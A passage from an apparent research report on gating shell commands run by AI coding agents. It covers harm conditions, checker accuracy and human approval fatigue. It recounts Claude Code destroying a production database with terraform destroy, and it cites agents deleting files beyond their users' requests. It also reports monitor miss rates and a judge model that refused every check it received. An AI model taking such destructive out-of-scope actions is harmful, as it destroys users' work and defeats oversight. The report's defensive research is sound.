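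By default, Azure's preview checks whether the user has permission to deploy, although a faster setting skips this check. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request. A gate that uses these previews therefore often needs credentials powerful enough to make the change. Its designers also have to be careful about what a preview runs. For example, a Terraform configuration can make Terraform run a local program during planning, so an agent that writes the configuration could make the preview itself harmful.

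### The DataTalks.Club database

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the systems behind DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was setting up a second website and had added it to the platform's existing Terraform configuration. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing a network.

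Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems, and its plan listed many resources to create. He noticed this and stopped the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked Claude to find and delete them with AWS's command-line tool.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. It then decided that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop Claude. The command deleted the whole platform, including the network, the load balancers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and other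 course records.

The loss began with a setup mistake on the new laptop (Fortune, 2026), but the missing state file only led to duplicate resources. The deletion came after Claude swapped in the old state file, which made the same `destroy` command apply to different resources. What `destroy` deletes depends on the state file, just as what `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes depends on `DIR`.

After the swap, a preview with `terraform plan -destroy` would have listed the real database among the resources to destroy. In this report's terms, its deletion was a must result, and a simple rule against deleting databases would have caught it. The old state file predated the duplicates, so the plan would presumably have listed none of the resources Claude was trying to remove. Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which suggests that Terraform didn't ask for confirmation.

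The preview couldn't have shown that Claude had the wrong state file. All the listed resources existed, and refreshing would have confirmed that. Terraform also has no record of what the user meant to delete, so a checker would have had to compare the plan with the request.

The backups are a less clear case. Deleting the database also deleted its automated snapshots, which Grigorev hadn't expected. Terraform didn't manage these snapshots as separate resources, so the plan wouldn't have listed their deletion separately. To flag this, a gate would have needed a command specification that included the effect. AWS support restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion from a snapshot that wasn't visible in Grigorev's account.

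Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and created backups outside Terraform. He also reviews every plan himself and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

### Checking configurations in advance

A preview covers one machine or account in its current state. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) instead checks a configuration for every possible starting state. It analyses configurations for Puppet, which installs software and sets up files and user accounts on many machines. Puppet can make these changes in any order unless the user specifies one, so the same configuration can work in testing and fail in production.

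In one example, a Puppet configuration installs the programming language Go and removes Perl. On the version of Ubuntu used, Go depended on Perl. If Puppet removes Perl first, installing Go brings Perl back, but if it installs Go first, removing Perl also removes Go. Both orders finish without an error, but the first leaves both languages installed and the second leaves neither.

Rehearsal translates each resource into a small program of operations such as creating a directory or removing a file. A solver then checks whether, from any given starting state, all permitted orders of the resources give the same result. A package may contain hundreds of files, so Rehearsal first uses abstract interpretation to find files that can't affect the answer. This analysis describes what a resource does to each path as "makes it a directory", "makes it a file with this content", "makes sure nothing is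 there", "doesn't touch it" or "unknown effect". If all permitted orders agree, Rehearsal also checks whether running the configuration twice has the same effect as running it once.

The researchers tested it on 13 public configurations. It found ordering bugs in the six that had them, including one nobody had found before, and finished each check in under two seconds. An earlier prototype that tried different orders in containers took hours to check fewer than ten resources.

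Within its model, Rehearsal's ordering check has no false alarms or misses. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the programs it checks have no loops and always finish. But Puppet files can also contain shell commands, and the researchers chose only configurations without them. The model also leaves out extra files that a package's installation script creates. The method works on a restricted language, so it doesn't cover the open-ended programs that agents often run.

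More recent studies mostly examine infrastructure files that language models write. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) explains that a file can pass static checks and still fail in the cloud, for instance because it names an outdated machine image. Its system therefore deploys each file for real and returns any errors to the model. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) reports that a system of this kind, IaCGen, improved deployment success, but security and agreement with the user's request stayed far lower.

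*IaC-Guard-V* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to fix a security problem in an infrastructure file by turning off a server's public address. The change was valid and looked like an improvement, but it didn't fix the problem. A preview would probably have described the change correctly without showing that the problem remained. The paper's checker tested whether the original problem was gone, and the model succeeded on its second attempt.

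None of these studies measures how often applying a harmless-looking plan destroys something, the figure a command gate would need most. *TerraProbe* (2026) proposes a gate that uses plans. When a model's repair affects access rights or networks, the gate requires a Terraform plan and rejects the repair if Terraform can't produce one. It then searches the plan for wildcards, which can give everyone access or allow every action, and holds the repair for review if it finds one.

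Such a rule needs to treat unknown values separately. If the text of an access policy is "known after apply", the plan contains no wildcard to find, so a simple search would let the policy through. Terraform's validation has a similar gap. According to the forum thread *No way to validate an unknown attribute value?*, validators normally skip unknown values and check them later, when Terraform has the real ones. That is reasonable for catching typing errors, but a gate that must return a result before the apply should return "undecided" for an unknown value.

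## Which outcomes count as harm, and can the rule be written down?

Simulation only predicts a command's effects, so a separate rule, the harm condition, is needed to determine which effects count as harm. For example, a preview can correctly show that a command will delete a database, but the deletion may be intended because the owner is closing the service. A checker that predicts every effect correctly can still apply the wrong rule.

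### Three kinds of condition

Let s be the machine's state before a command, s′ its state afterwards, and r what the user asked for. Harm conditions differ in which of these they depend on:

| Kind | Depends on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | s′ | `/home` must still exist |
| Relational | s and s′ | No file's contents may disappear unless a backup exists |
| Task-dependent | s, s′ and r | Only files the user meant to delete may disappear |

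Suppose an agent proposes `rm -r ~/old-site`, and no backup of that folder exists. If the user asked the agent to delete the folder, the fixed and task-dependent rules correctly allow the command, while the relational rule flags it by mistake. If the user only asked the agent to free some disk space, the fixed rule misses the loss and the relational rule flags it. The task-dependent rule could allow or flag the command, because the request doesn't specify which files the user is willing to lose.

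Relational conditions are harder to analyse than fixed ones because the analyser has to retain facts about the starting state as it works through the commands. The three-file loop can end with a single file called `D`, and an analyser that has not kept a record of the other files cannot distinguish this from an ordinary result.

SaSh checks conditions of the first two kinds. Its rule about critical paths is fixed, and its rule about losing unread data is relational. But reading a file is a crude substitute for backing it up. A script that prints `thesis.txt` on the screen and then deletes it passes the unread-data check, even though the text is gone.

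### The bug SaSh missed

The one documented bug that SaSh missed is in `debootstrap`, a script that installs a basic Debian system into a directory. Drummond (2016), in *debootstrap*, reported it to Debian after losing an entire `/home` partition. Drummond had an old 32-bit system in `/chroot/i386`, planned to replace it, and first wanted to see which packages the installer would use. The command was roughly this:

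```
debootstrap --print-debs /chroot/i386
```

To work out the list, `debootstrap` downloads package information into the named directory, then prints the list and deletes the directory. Arch Linux's copy of the manual includes an instruction to name an empty or nonexistent directory and a warning about the deletion. Drummond admitted misunderstanding a similar note. `/home` had also been mounted inside the old system during an earlier experiment, so it appeared there as a subdirectory. `debootstrap` printed the list and then began deleting the files in `/home`.

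Lazarek and colleagues say SaSh missed the bug because it depends on what the developer intended. SaSh would have reported it if they had set the tool to treat every user-supplied path as critical. But scripts often delete user-supplied paths for good reasons, so that rule is off by default to avoid many false warnings. SaSh did find an older bug involving the same option of the same buggy tool. When the directory argument was empty, the script deleted the current directory, which is suspicious whatever the user wanted.

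A gate could have prevented part of Drummond's loss by checking the machine's state. It could have detected that `/home` was mounted inside the target, and a fixed rule protecting `/home` would then have been enough. But suppose nothing was mounted there, and the old system held the only copy of somebody's work. One user runs `debootstrap --print-debs` on the directory to see a list, and another runs `rm -r` on it to delete it. Both commands start from the same state and delete the directory, so a condition that depends only on s and s′ must give both users the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Better prediction can't fix this, because the two cases differ in r.

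Repairing the script raised the same problem. Schauer replied in *debootstrap* (2016) that the script wrongly deleted files that were there beforehand and crossed into other file systems. Schauer's patch allowed the deletion only if the directory had been empty at the start, and kept it within one file system. Yamane (2018), in *debootstrap*, objected that this would break `--make-tarball`, which packs the downloaded packages into an archive and is then supposed to delete the directory. Yamane's version kept a non-empty directory only when the user had chosen `--print-debs`, so the rule now depended on the user's request as well as the directory's state.

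Even that rule was wrong as first written. It tested for existing files with `[ -e "$TARGET"/* ]`, but Burchardt (2018), in *debootstrap*, showed that this test gives an error when the wildcard matches several files. The script would have taken the error to mean that the directory was empty, and deleted its contents. Debian released a fix in April 2018, twenty months after the report.

### Don't disturb, and tidy up afterwards

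Researchers were already working on this problem in the 1990s. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a "softbot", or software robot, that used a Unix shell, email and file commands to carry out requests. A companion paper, *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), gives the hypothetical example of a softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. The paper proposes two kinds of constraint to prevent this.

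The first is `dont-disturb(C)`, where C is a statement about the world. To protect files without a backup, C could be "f is on tape, or f still exists", for every file f. Let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every f and every j:

if C holds for f in W₀, then C holds for f in Wⱼ

A `dont-disturb` constraint is a relational condition, and only new violations count. A softbot that mustn't make files publicly readable doesn't have to fix a file that was already public. Doing nothing satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint, so they can never contradict each other.

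The softbot's planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, checks the constraints before it adds an action. For each effect, it works out the circumstances in which that effect would violate a constraint. Deleting `paper.tex` violates the one above if `paper.tex` isn't on tape. The planner then has four options:

- **Disavow:** if the effect was already true at the start, the planner can ignore it. That doesn't apply here, because `paper.tex` exists.
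- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make that condition false first. In this model, `rm` always deletes, so this doesn't help either.
- **Evade:** the planner can satisfy the constraint another way, by copying the file to tape before deleting it.
- **Refuse:** the planner can drop the action and look for another way to free space.

The time for each check grows only with the number of effects times the size of the constraint. A command gate could also use the third option by requiring a backup instead of blocking the command.

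The second constraint, `restore(C)`, needs to hold only at the end, and the user's goal overrides it. A softbot that unpacks old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards, unless the user wanted them unpacked. The planner first finds a way to achieve the goal, then adds clean-up steps, skipping any that are impossible. It can therefore choose an action whose mess can't be undone, even when another action would have made no mess.

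Weld and Etzioni assume that the softbot has complete information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world and that every effect is predictable. An analyser that can represent unknown values could relax the first assumption. If it can't determine whether `paper.tex` is on tape, it returns "undecided", and the gate can check the tape.

A bigger problem for everyday use is that `dont-disturb` takes priority even over direct orders, so a user who asks to delete a worthless folder without a backup gets a refusal or a pointless backup. It would make sense to combine the two constraints by checking after every action but allowing losses that the goal requires. "Delete `~/old-site`" requires losing that folder, whereas "free some disk space" doesn't require losing any particular file. A program can work this out for the softbot because its goal is a logical formula, but users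 of today's agents state their goals in ordinary sentences.

### Working out what the user meant

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the request does not authorise it "explicitly or implicitly" and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. Simulation can check whether an action changes something or reads something sensitive, but not whether the request authorised it. In one of the paper's scenarios, the user asks for a tidy-up of five files, two of which are rubbish. Three of the four agents tested also deleted `.env.old`, the only copy of the production passwords. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines the permitted scope as what "a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized". That is a sensible standard for a human or language-model judge, but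 a program analyser can't evaluate it.

A task-dependent rule can still be exact if somebody writes it for a particular task. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for 69 kinds of operations task in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. For each one, they listed the objects the agent should change and the objects it must leave alone. A script compares the system before and after the agent acts and checks the changes against these lists, so applying the rule doesn't require a language model. But the researchers built the tasks and knew the right answers, whereas a gate's rule has to come from somewhere else.

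**The user's request** is the obvious source of the rule, but often omits it. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 143 actions that went beyond the permitted scope. In 132 of them, neither the request nor the agent's tool outputs contained the rule that the action broke. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the permission checker approved. When the researchers added that only the user's own files could be deleted, the checker blocked the same action.

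They also tested whether more information about the targets would help. Without the missing rules, the miss rate stayed near 60% even when the checking models could see tool outputs and each target's owner and status. With the rules, the same information cut it from 9% to 1%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague only matters if the rule says to leave colleagues' files alone. (Yang and colleagues took their added rules from the benchmark's answers, so the rules were complete and correct. They didn't test partial or mistaken ones.)

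**Written policies** supply rules that users forget to mention. Anthropic's judge has more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to shared jobs the agent didn't create. It checks these first, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but was wrong about consent, treating a remark like "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

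A policy's wording also affects how accurately models apply it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) compares policies written as definitions with versions that include examples. The examples improved recall and false-positive rates for the models compared.

**Labels on resources** turn part of the question about intent into a question about state, because a simulation can treat a label such as "protected" on a database or "owner: alex" on a file as another fact about the state. Doshi and colleagues propose labels for tools and data that feed into four kinds of rule, which block flows, require steps, allow flows, or require the user to confirm. But a label stays the same from task to task, so one that marks a database as important can't show that the owner wants to delete it today.

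### Fixed rules or rules inferred from the task?

A developer can review a fixed rule once and test it, and an attacker can't change it by planting text. A narrow fixed rule also causes few false alarms, since hardly any legitimate command deletes `/home`. Rules that a language model infers from a request lack these advantages. If the model misreads the request, a sound analysis may correctly prove that a command obeys the wrong rule. Doshi and colleagues avoid some of this problem by recommending agents with one narrow job, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. They can write exact rules for their example, an agent that only resolves calendar conflicts, but a coding agent with a shell has a far broader job.

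Narrow fixed rules would also have allowed the deletion of `.env.old` and the colleague's experiment files. A longer list could cover file names like `.env.old`, but it would also raise more false alarms. It wouldn't work for the experiment files, because whether deleting them is right depends on whether their owner asked for it.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such task-specific rules can be short. Just eight statements covered their 128 operations tasks and gave the right label for all 389 pairs of requests and targets they observed. One allows the agent to delete only files in the development area that belong to the user Alex and to the component `auth`. As a harm condition, it becomes:

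harm if deleted files ⊄ {x : area(x) = dev, owner(x) = alex, component(x) = auth}

An analyser can apply this directly. If it can't see a file's owner, the verdict is "undecided" and the gate looks the owner up.

This suggests that a language model could draft the rule from the request, the user could confirm it once, and a program could apply it to every command in the task. One question such as "only your own files?" is probably much easier to answer well than fifty requests to approve a command. But nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often an agent would need to ask.

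Fixed rules would still be useful as a first layer. An inferred rule could add restrictions, but only the user's explicit words could lift a fixed rule. The gate would also have to judge permission separately from severity. In one run with the scope spelled out, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, but approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its stated reasons mentioned that the effects were small, limited or reversible.

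## How often do command checkers catch harm, and how often do they raise false alarms?

Nobody seems to have built a full simulation of agents' commands, so there are no error rates for one. Researchers have measured simpler checkers, and a simulation would be worth building only if it outperformed them. The results depend heavily on the test. Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode, which uses Anthropic's language-model judge, range from about 6% to 81%.

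### How CARE scores a command

CARE, the mostly rule-based checker by Liu and colleagues, gives each command four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What raises it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | Ways of running hidden or downloaded code | 1.00 for piping text into a shell, 0.05 for an ordinary pipe |
| Meaning | The kind of program and its flags | 0 for `ls`, 0.15 for `cp`, 0.75 for `sudo` |
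| Path | Sensitive locations, especially when the command writes to them | 0.10 for reading from `/etc`, 0.70 for writing to it |
| Pattern | A match with one of 139 known dangerous shapes | 0.75 for copying files to another machine |

It then combines them:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Between those scores, it blocks the command if one sign of danger is strong enough by itself, such as a write to a system file. Otherwise it passes the command to a language model, with instructions to block it when unsure. For example, `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` copies a finished program to a server. It gets 0.40 for meaning, 0.75 for pattern and 0 for the rest, for a combined score of 0.345, and the language model allows it.

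CARE looks up links on the disk but doesn't simulate anything, and its score isn't a probability. It checks each command in isolation, so if an agent sets `DIR` in one command and runs `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` in the next, CARE can't use the value of `DIR` when it checks the second command.

CARE gives a program it doesn't recognise 0.35 for meaning. If nothing else is suspicious, `./tidy` scores 0.105 overall, which is below the limit of 0.15, so it passes, much as it would if the checker assumed that unknown programs change nothing. When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.10, the version of CARE without a language model caught 96.82% of harmful commands, up from 75.91%, but it also flagged 23.10% of harmless ones, up from 1.82%. Unknown programs, at 0.105, and simple downloads, at 0.12, score between the two limits, so they probably account for much of both increases.

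### The test of 549 commands

The main test has 220 harmful commands, mostly from public collections of attack techniques, and 329 harmless ones. These are the results, with precision worked out from the counts:

| Checker | Harmful commands caught | Harmless commands flagged | Precision | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARE | 167 (75.91%) | 3 (0.91%) | 98% | 2.32 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 167 (75.91%) | 6 (1.82%) | 97% | 0.34 ms |
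| Language-model judge | 148 (67.27%) | 37 (11.25%) | 80% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 181 (82.27%) | 151 (45.90%) | 55% | 17.25 ms |
| 22 text patterns | 38 (17.27%) | 0 | 100% | 0.01 ms |

CARE does very well here, but the systems it is compared with aren't that strong. Granite Guardian is a small IBM model for detecting unsafe text, not shell commands. The judge is an open model with 30 billion parameters that receives the command without the surrounding conversation, so its results are weak evidence of how well the judges in current products perform.

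False alarms also keep agents from finishing harmless tasks. In a test that gave an agent five turns to complete each harmless task, the agent solved 65.33% of tasks with CARE, the same as with no checker, and 49.33% with Granite Guardian.

Only 26 of the 220 harmful commands are classed as destroying data. CARE caught 23 of those, the judge 22 and Granite Guardian 24. The three are therefore about equally good at catching the kind of harm that matters most here, but CARE raises far fewer false alarms.

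Without path analysis, the static version's recall fell from 75.91% to 52.73%, and it missed 51 more commands. This suggests that where a command acts matters a great deal. But the experiment removed both the list of sensitive locations and the lookup of links on the disk, so it doesn't show how much the lookup contributed.

The test also couldn't show what a simulation would add, because each command is labeled harmful or harmless regardless of the machine it runs on. Such a test can't account for a command like `make clean && make`, which deletes a build folder in one workspace and the source code in another.

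CARE's false-positive rate rose to between 8% and 13% on three other test sets, one of which was made of disguised commands. However, these sets were drawn from a pool in which nearly a third of the harmless commands had been chosen because they look dangerous. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a sandbox. Without a checker, 74.83% ran successfully, compared with 37.33% under the static version of CARE and 52.50% under full CARE. The full version did worse than the static one because its language model approved commands that the static rules had flagged. That may be partly because the same model had written the attacks.

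### AgentTrust and commands with two meanings

AgentTrust, Yang's checker with 170 rules, returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. "Warn" lets the command run. "Review" passes it to a person or a second check, so it is the closest verdict to "undecided". AgentTrust also returns "review" if the checker itself fails.

Yang reports that a rule-based checker gave the correct verdict on 95.0% of 300 scenarios and 96.7% of another 630. But the rules had already been patched when Yang ran the second test, so that test doesn't measure how accurate they are on new commands. A later version adds a language-model judge that overrides the rules only when its confidence is high. Yang found that the judge cut the miss rate on the 630 scenarios from 6.1% to 0.9% and left the false-positive rate at 2.1%.

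On a new and more realistic set, the rules' accuracy dropped to 48.1%, while four language-model judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Yang then wrote more rules for cloud services and other infrastructure. These raised the rules' accuracy to 56% but made no difference in the database, monitoring and software supply chain categories.

According to Yang, this happens because a harmful command and a harmless one can have the same text. Someone might run `kubectl get secret` to debug a service or to steal a password. A simulation wouldn't help tell these uses apart, because the difference is what the user wants. It could help with other cases Yang puts in the same group, where the verdict depends on a fact about the system, such as what a file contains or where a server is.

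### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic's judge works in two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. Anthropic publishes figures for each:

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Made-up data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

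The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it comes from real sessions, but with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude mistakes nobody noticed.

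Outside researchers got much worse results on harder requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks with deliberately vague limits, such as cleaning up old files without being told whose. Yang and colleagues later ran the same tasks with newer versions of three products. Adding Anthropic's study with paid testers gives this picture of auto mode:

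| Test | Missed | Falsely blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests, April 2026 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands, August 2026 | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests, November 2026 | 54% | 37% |

These numbers are consistent because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while most of the out-of-scope actions in the vague tasks broke rules that the judge had never been given. The gap is even bigger for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for its recall on overeager actions as 90.3%, but Yang and colleagues found that it missed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, a recall of 7%.

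On the vague tasks, Claude Code's judge blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones. There were so few actions that this difference could easily be due to chance. Its verdicts also varied, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs. An analyser that follows fixed rules would at least give the same answer each time.

Switching to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, left only one miss in 24, but the model refused to answer every time a command reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. An analyser that returned "undecided" for everything would look just as good if the test counted only misses.

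The 70.3% miss rate covers only the actions that reached the judge. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, and 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits of this kind. With those included, the miss rate was 81.0%. For example, when the usual clean-up command wasn't available, agents achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. A simulation that covered only shell commands would also miss these edits.

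Tests probably disagree partly because they define harm differently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than that, but a checker's error rates will always depend on whose labels the test uses.

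### What happens when harm is rare

Two fifths of the commands in CARE's test are harmful, so its precision would fall sharply in ordinary work, just as Caper's would. Let π be the share of commands that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Then

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

With each checker's rates from the test, this gives:

| Precision of | On the test set | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
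| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARE | 98% | 46% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Language-model judge | 80% | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian | 55% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a command is harmful by R/F, the share of harmful commands the checker flags divided by the share of harmless commands it flags. This ratio is about 83 for CARE, 6 for the judge and 1.8 for Granite Guardian. If one command in a thousand is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999, and CARE's flag raises them to 83 to 999. For a flag to be right half the time, R/F would have to be 999, so even a checker that caught every harmful command would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

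Auto mode's published recall is about 200 times its published false-positive rate. If both rates held for the same stream of commands, and one command in a thousand were harmful, its precision would be about 17%. Better-written policies can also help. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, adding examples to the policy raised one model's recall from 86.4% to 98.5% and cut its false-positive rate from 1.12% to 0.37%. With one harmful command in a thousand, that would raise its precision from 7% to 21%.

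All of these numbers are rough. CARE's false-positive rate is based on three false alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.7%, even for commands like the ones in the test. If one command in a thousand is harmful, CARE's precision could then be anywhere from 3% to 20%. To show that a checker's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, you'd need to run it on about 3,000 harmless commands without a single false alarm.

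The share of harmful commands in everyday use is also uncertain, and none of these studies measures it. It clearly depends on how the user phrases the request. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, between 10% and 42% of the tasks ended with changes outside the permitted scope, depending on the product. When they stated the scope and ran everything again, none of the 384 runs did. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a similar result from the benchmark by Qu and colleagues: removing the statement of scope raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. (Both sets of tasks tempt the agent to go too far, so ordinary rates should be lower.)

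Low precision doesn't necessarily mean a checker is bad. If clearer requests or better agents make harmful commands ten times rarer, the user is much safer, but nearly all of the checker's flags will be false alarms.

A definite verdict of harm from a sound simulation avoids this problem, because F is zero for such verdicts as long as the command specifications and the harm condition are right. "Undecided" verdicts can still be false alarms. If a simulation returned "undecided" for two unknown programs in every ten commands, and each counted as an alarm, its precision would be about 0.5% when one command in a thousand is harmful, far below CARE's.

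### When should the gate ask a person?

Low precision may be acceptable if a false alarm costs little and a miss costs a lot. Let p be the probability that a command is harmful, given everything the gate knows, and compare the expected costs:

| Action | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Allow | pL, where L is the loss if the harm happens |
| Block | (1 − p)B, where B is the cost of blocking a harmless command |
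| Ask | c, the cost of the interruption, if the person always answers correctly |

Asking is cheapest when c is less than both of the other costs, which means

c/L < p < 1 − c/B

Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute, a wrongly blocked command wastes 20 minutes, and a harmful command destroys a 40-hour week of work, or 2,400 minutes. The gate should ask whenever p, the probability that a command is harmful, is between 0.04% and 95%. If one command in a thousand is harmful, p starts at 0.1%, so a gate with no checker should ask about every command. With CARE, p becomes 7.7% for a flagged command and 0.024% for an unflagged one, so the gate can ask about flagged commands and allow the rest. In this example, the checker's main benefit is sparing the user questions about the 99% of commands that it doesn't flag.

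But people don't always answer correctly. If the person catches only a fraction q of harmful commands and approves all harmless ones, asking costs c + p(1 − q)L. It is then better than allowing when p > c/(qL), and better than blocking when p < (B − c)/(B + (1 − q)L). With the same costs as before:

| Share of harmful commands the person catches | Ask when p is between |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.04% and 95% |
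| 50% | 0.08% and 1.6% |
| 17% | 0.25% and 0.94% |
| 5% | Never |

The last two rows use the catch rates of Anthropic's testers, which were 17% early in a session and 5% after fifty or more prompts. When CARE has flagged a command, asking a person with the 17% catch rate loses an expected 154 minutes, because that person will probably approve the command if it is harmful. Blocking it loses 18 minutes. With the 5% catch rate, asking is not the best choice at any value of p, so the gate should allow the command when p is below 0.83% and block it when p is above that.

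The costs are invented and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so the exact limits aren't reliable. A more robust result is that asking a person makes sense over a narrower range when that person is worse at spotting harm.

An "undecided" verdict doesn't include a probability, so to use this rule, somebody would have to record how often undecided commands turn out to be harmful. If one in a thousand were harmful, a gate with a tired user should allow the command when a week of work is at stake and block it when ten weeks are. A simulation could help with that choice even when it can't determine whether the command will do harm, because it can list the files that might be lost.

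The products already keep B low by letting the agent continue after a block. Auto mode returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. Auto mode involves the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a similar limit. Codex stops the turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

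### Approval fatigue

Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later reported 97%. These figures alone don't show that users click without reading, though people often cite them as proof. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. The planted commands are much better evidence, because testers should have rejected every one but approved them 86% of the time.

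Other studies also suggest that people review agents' work less carefully over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. Reviewing code differs from approving a command, and the agents may have improved in ways the study didn't capture, although the size of the code changes stayed the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry.

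Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

A sound analyser has perfect recall in theory, because it flags every command it can't prove harmless. But when a simulation returns "undecided" and asks the user, a harmful command is stopped only if the user rejects it. A user who approved harmful and harmless commands alike 93% of the time would stop only 7% of the harmful commands they were asked about. If two in every ten commands were undecided, the user would reach the fiftieth question after only 250 commands. By their fiftieth question, Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of harmful commands.

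Turan simulated a reviewer who tires as the questions add up. The reviewer is perfect for the first 25 questions, then loses 2 percentage points of accuracy with each further question, down to a minimum of 20%. When the gate asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including some it allowed without asking. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often a gate should ask real people.

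Making permission prompts more informative might help as much as showing fewer of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 31 of the reports the prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed the command and not its effect on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews existing designs and concludes that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on one line, is among the least informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that only irreversible actions should require extra confirmation.

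Some evidence suggests that people engage when they have something to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of permission requests, though part of that gap exists because plans are more open to disagreement than commands. A simulation could give users something to judge by turning "Allow `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`?" into "If `DIR` is empty, this deletes every folder on the machine". Nobody appears to have tested whether users would catch more harm that way.

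## Why does the trade-off break when part of the environment cannot be seen?

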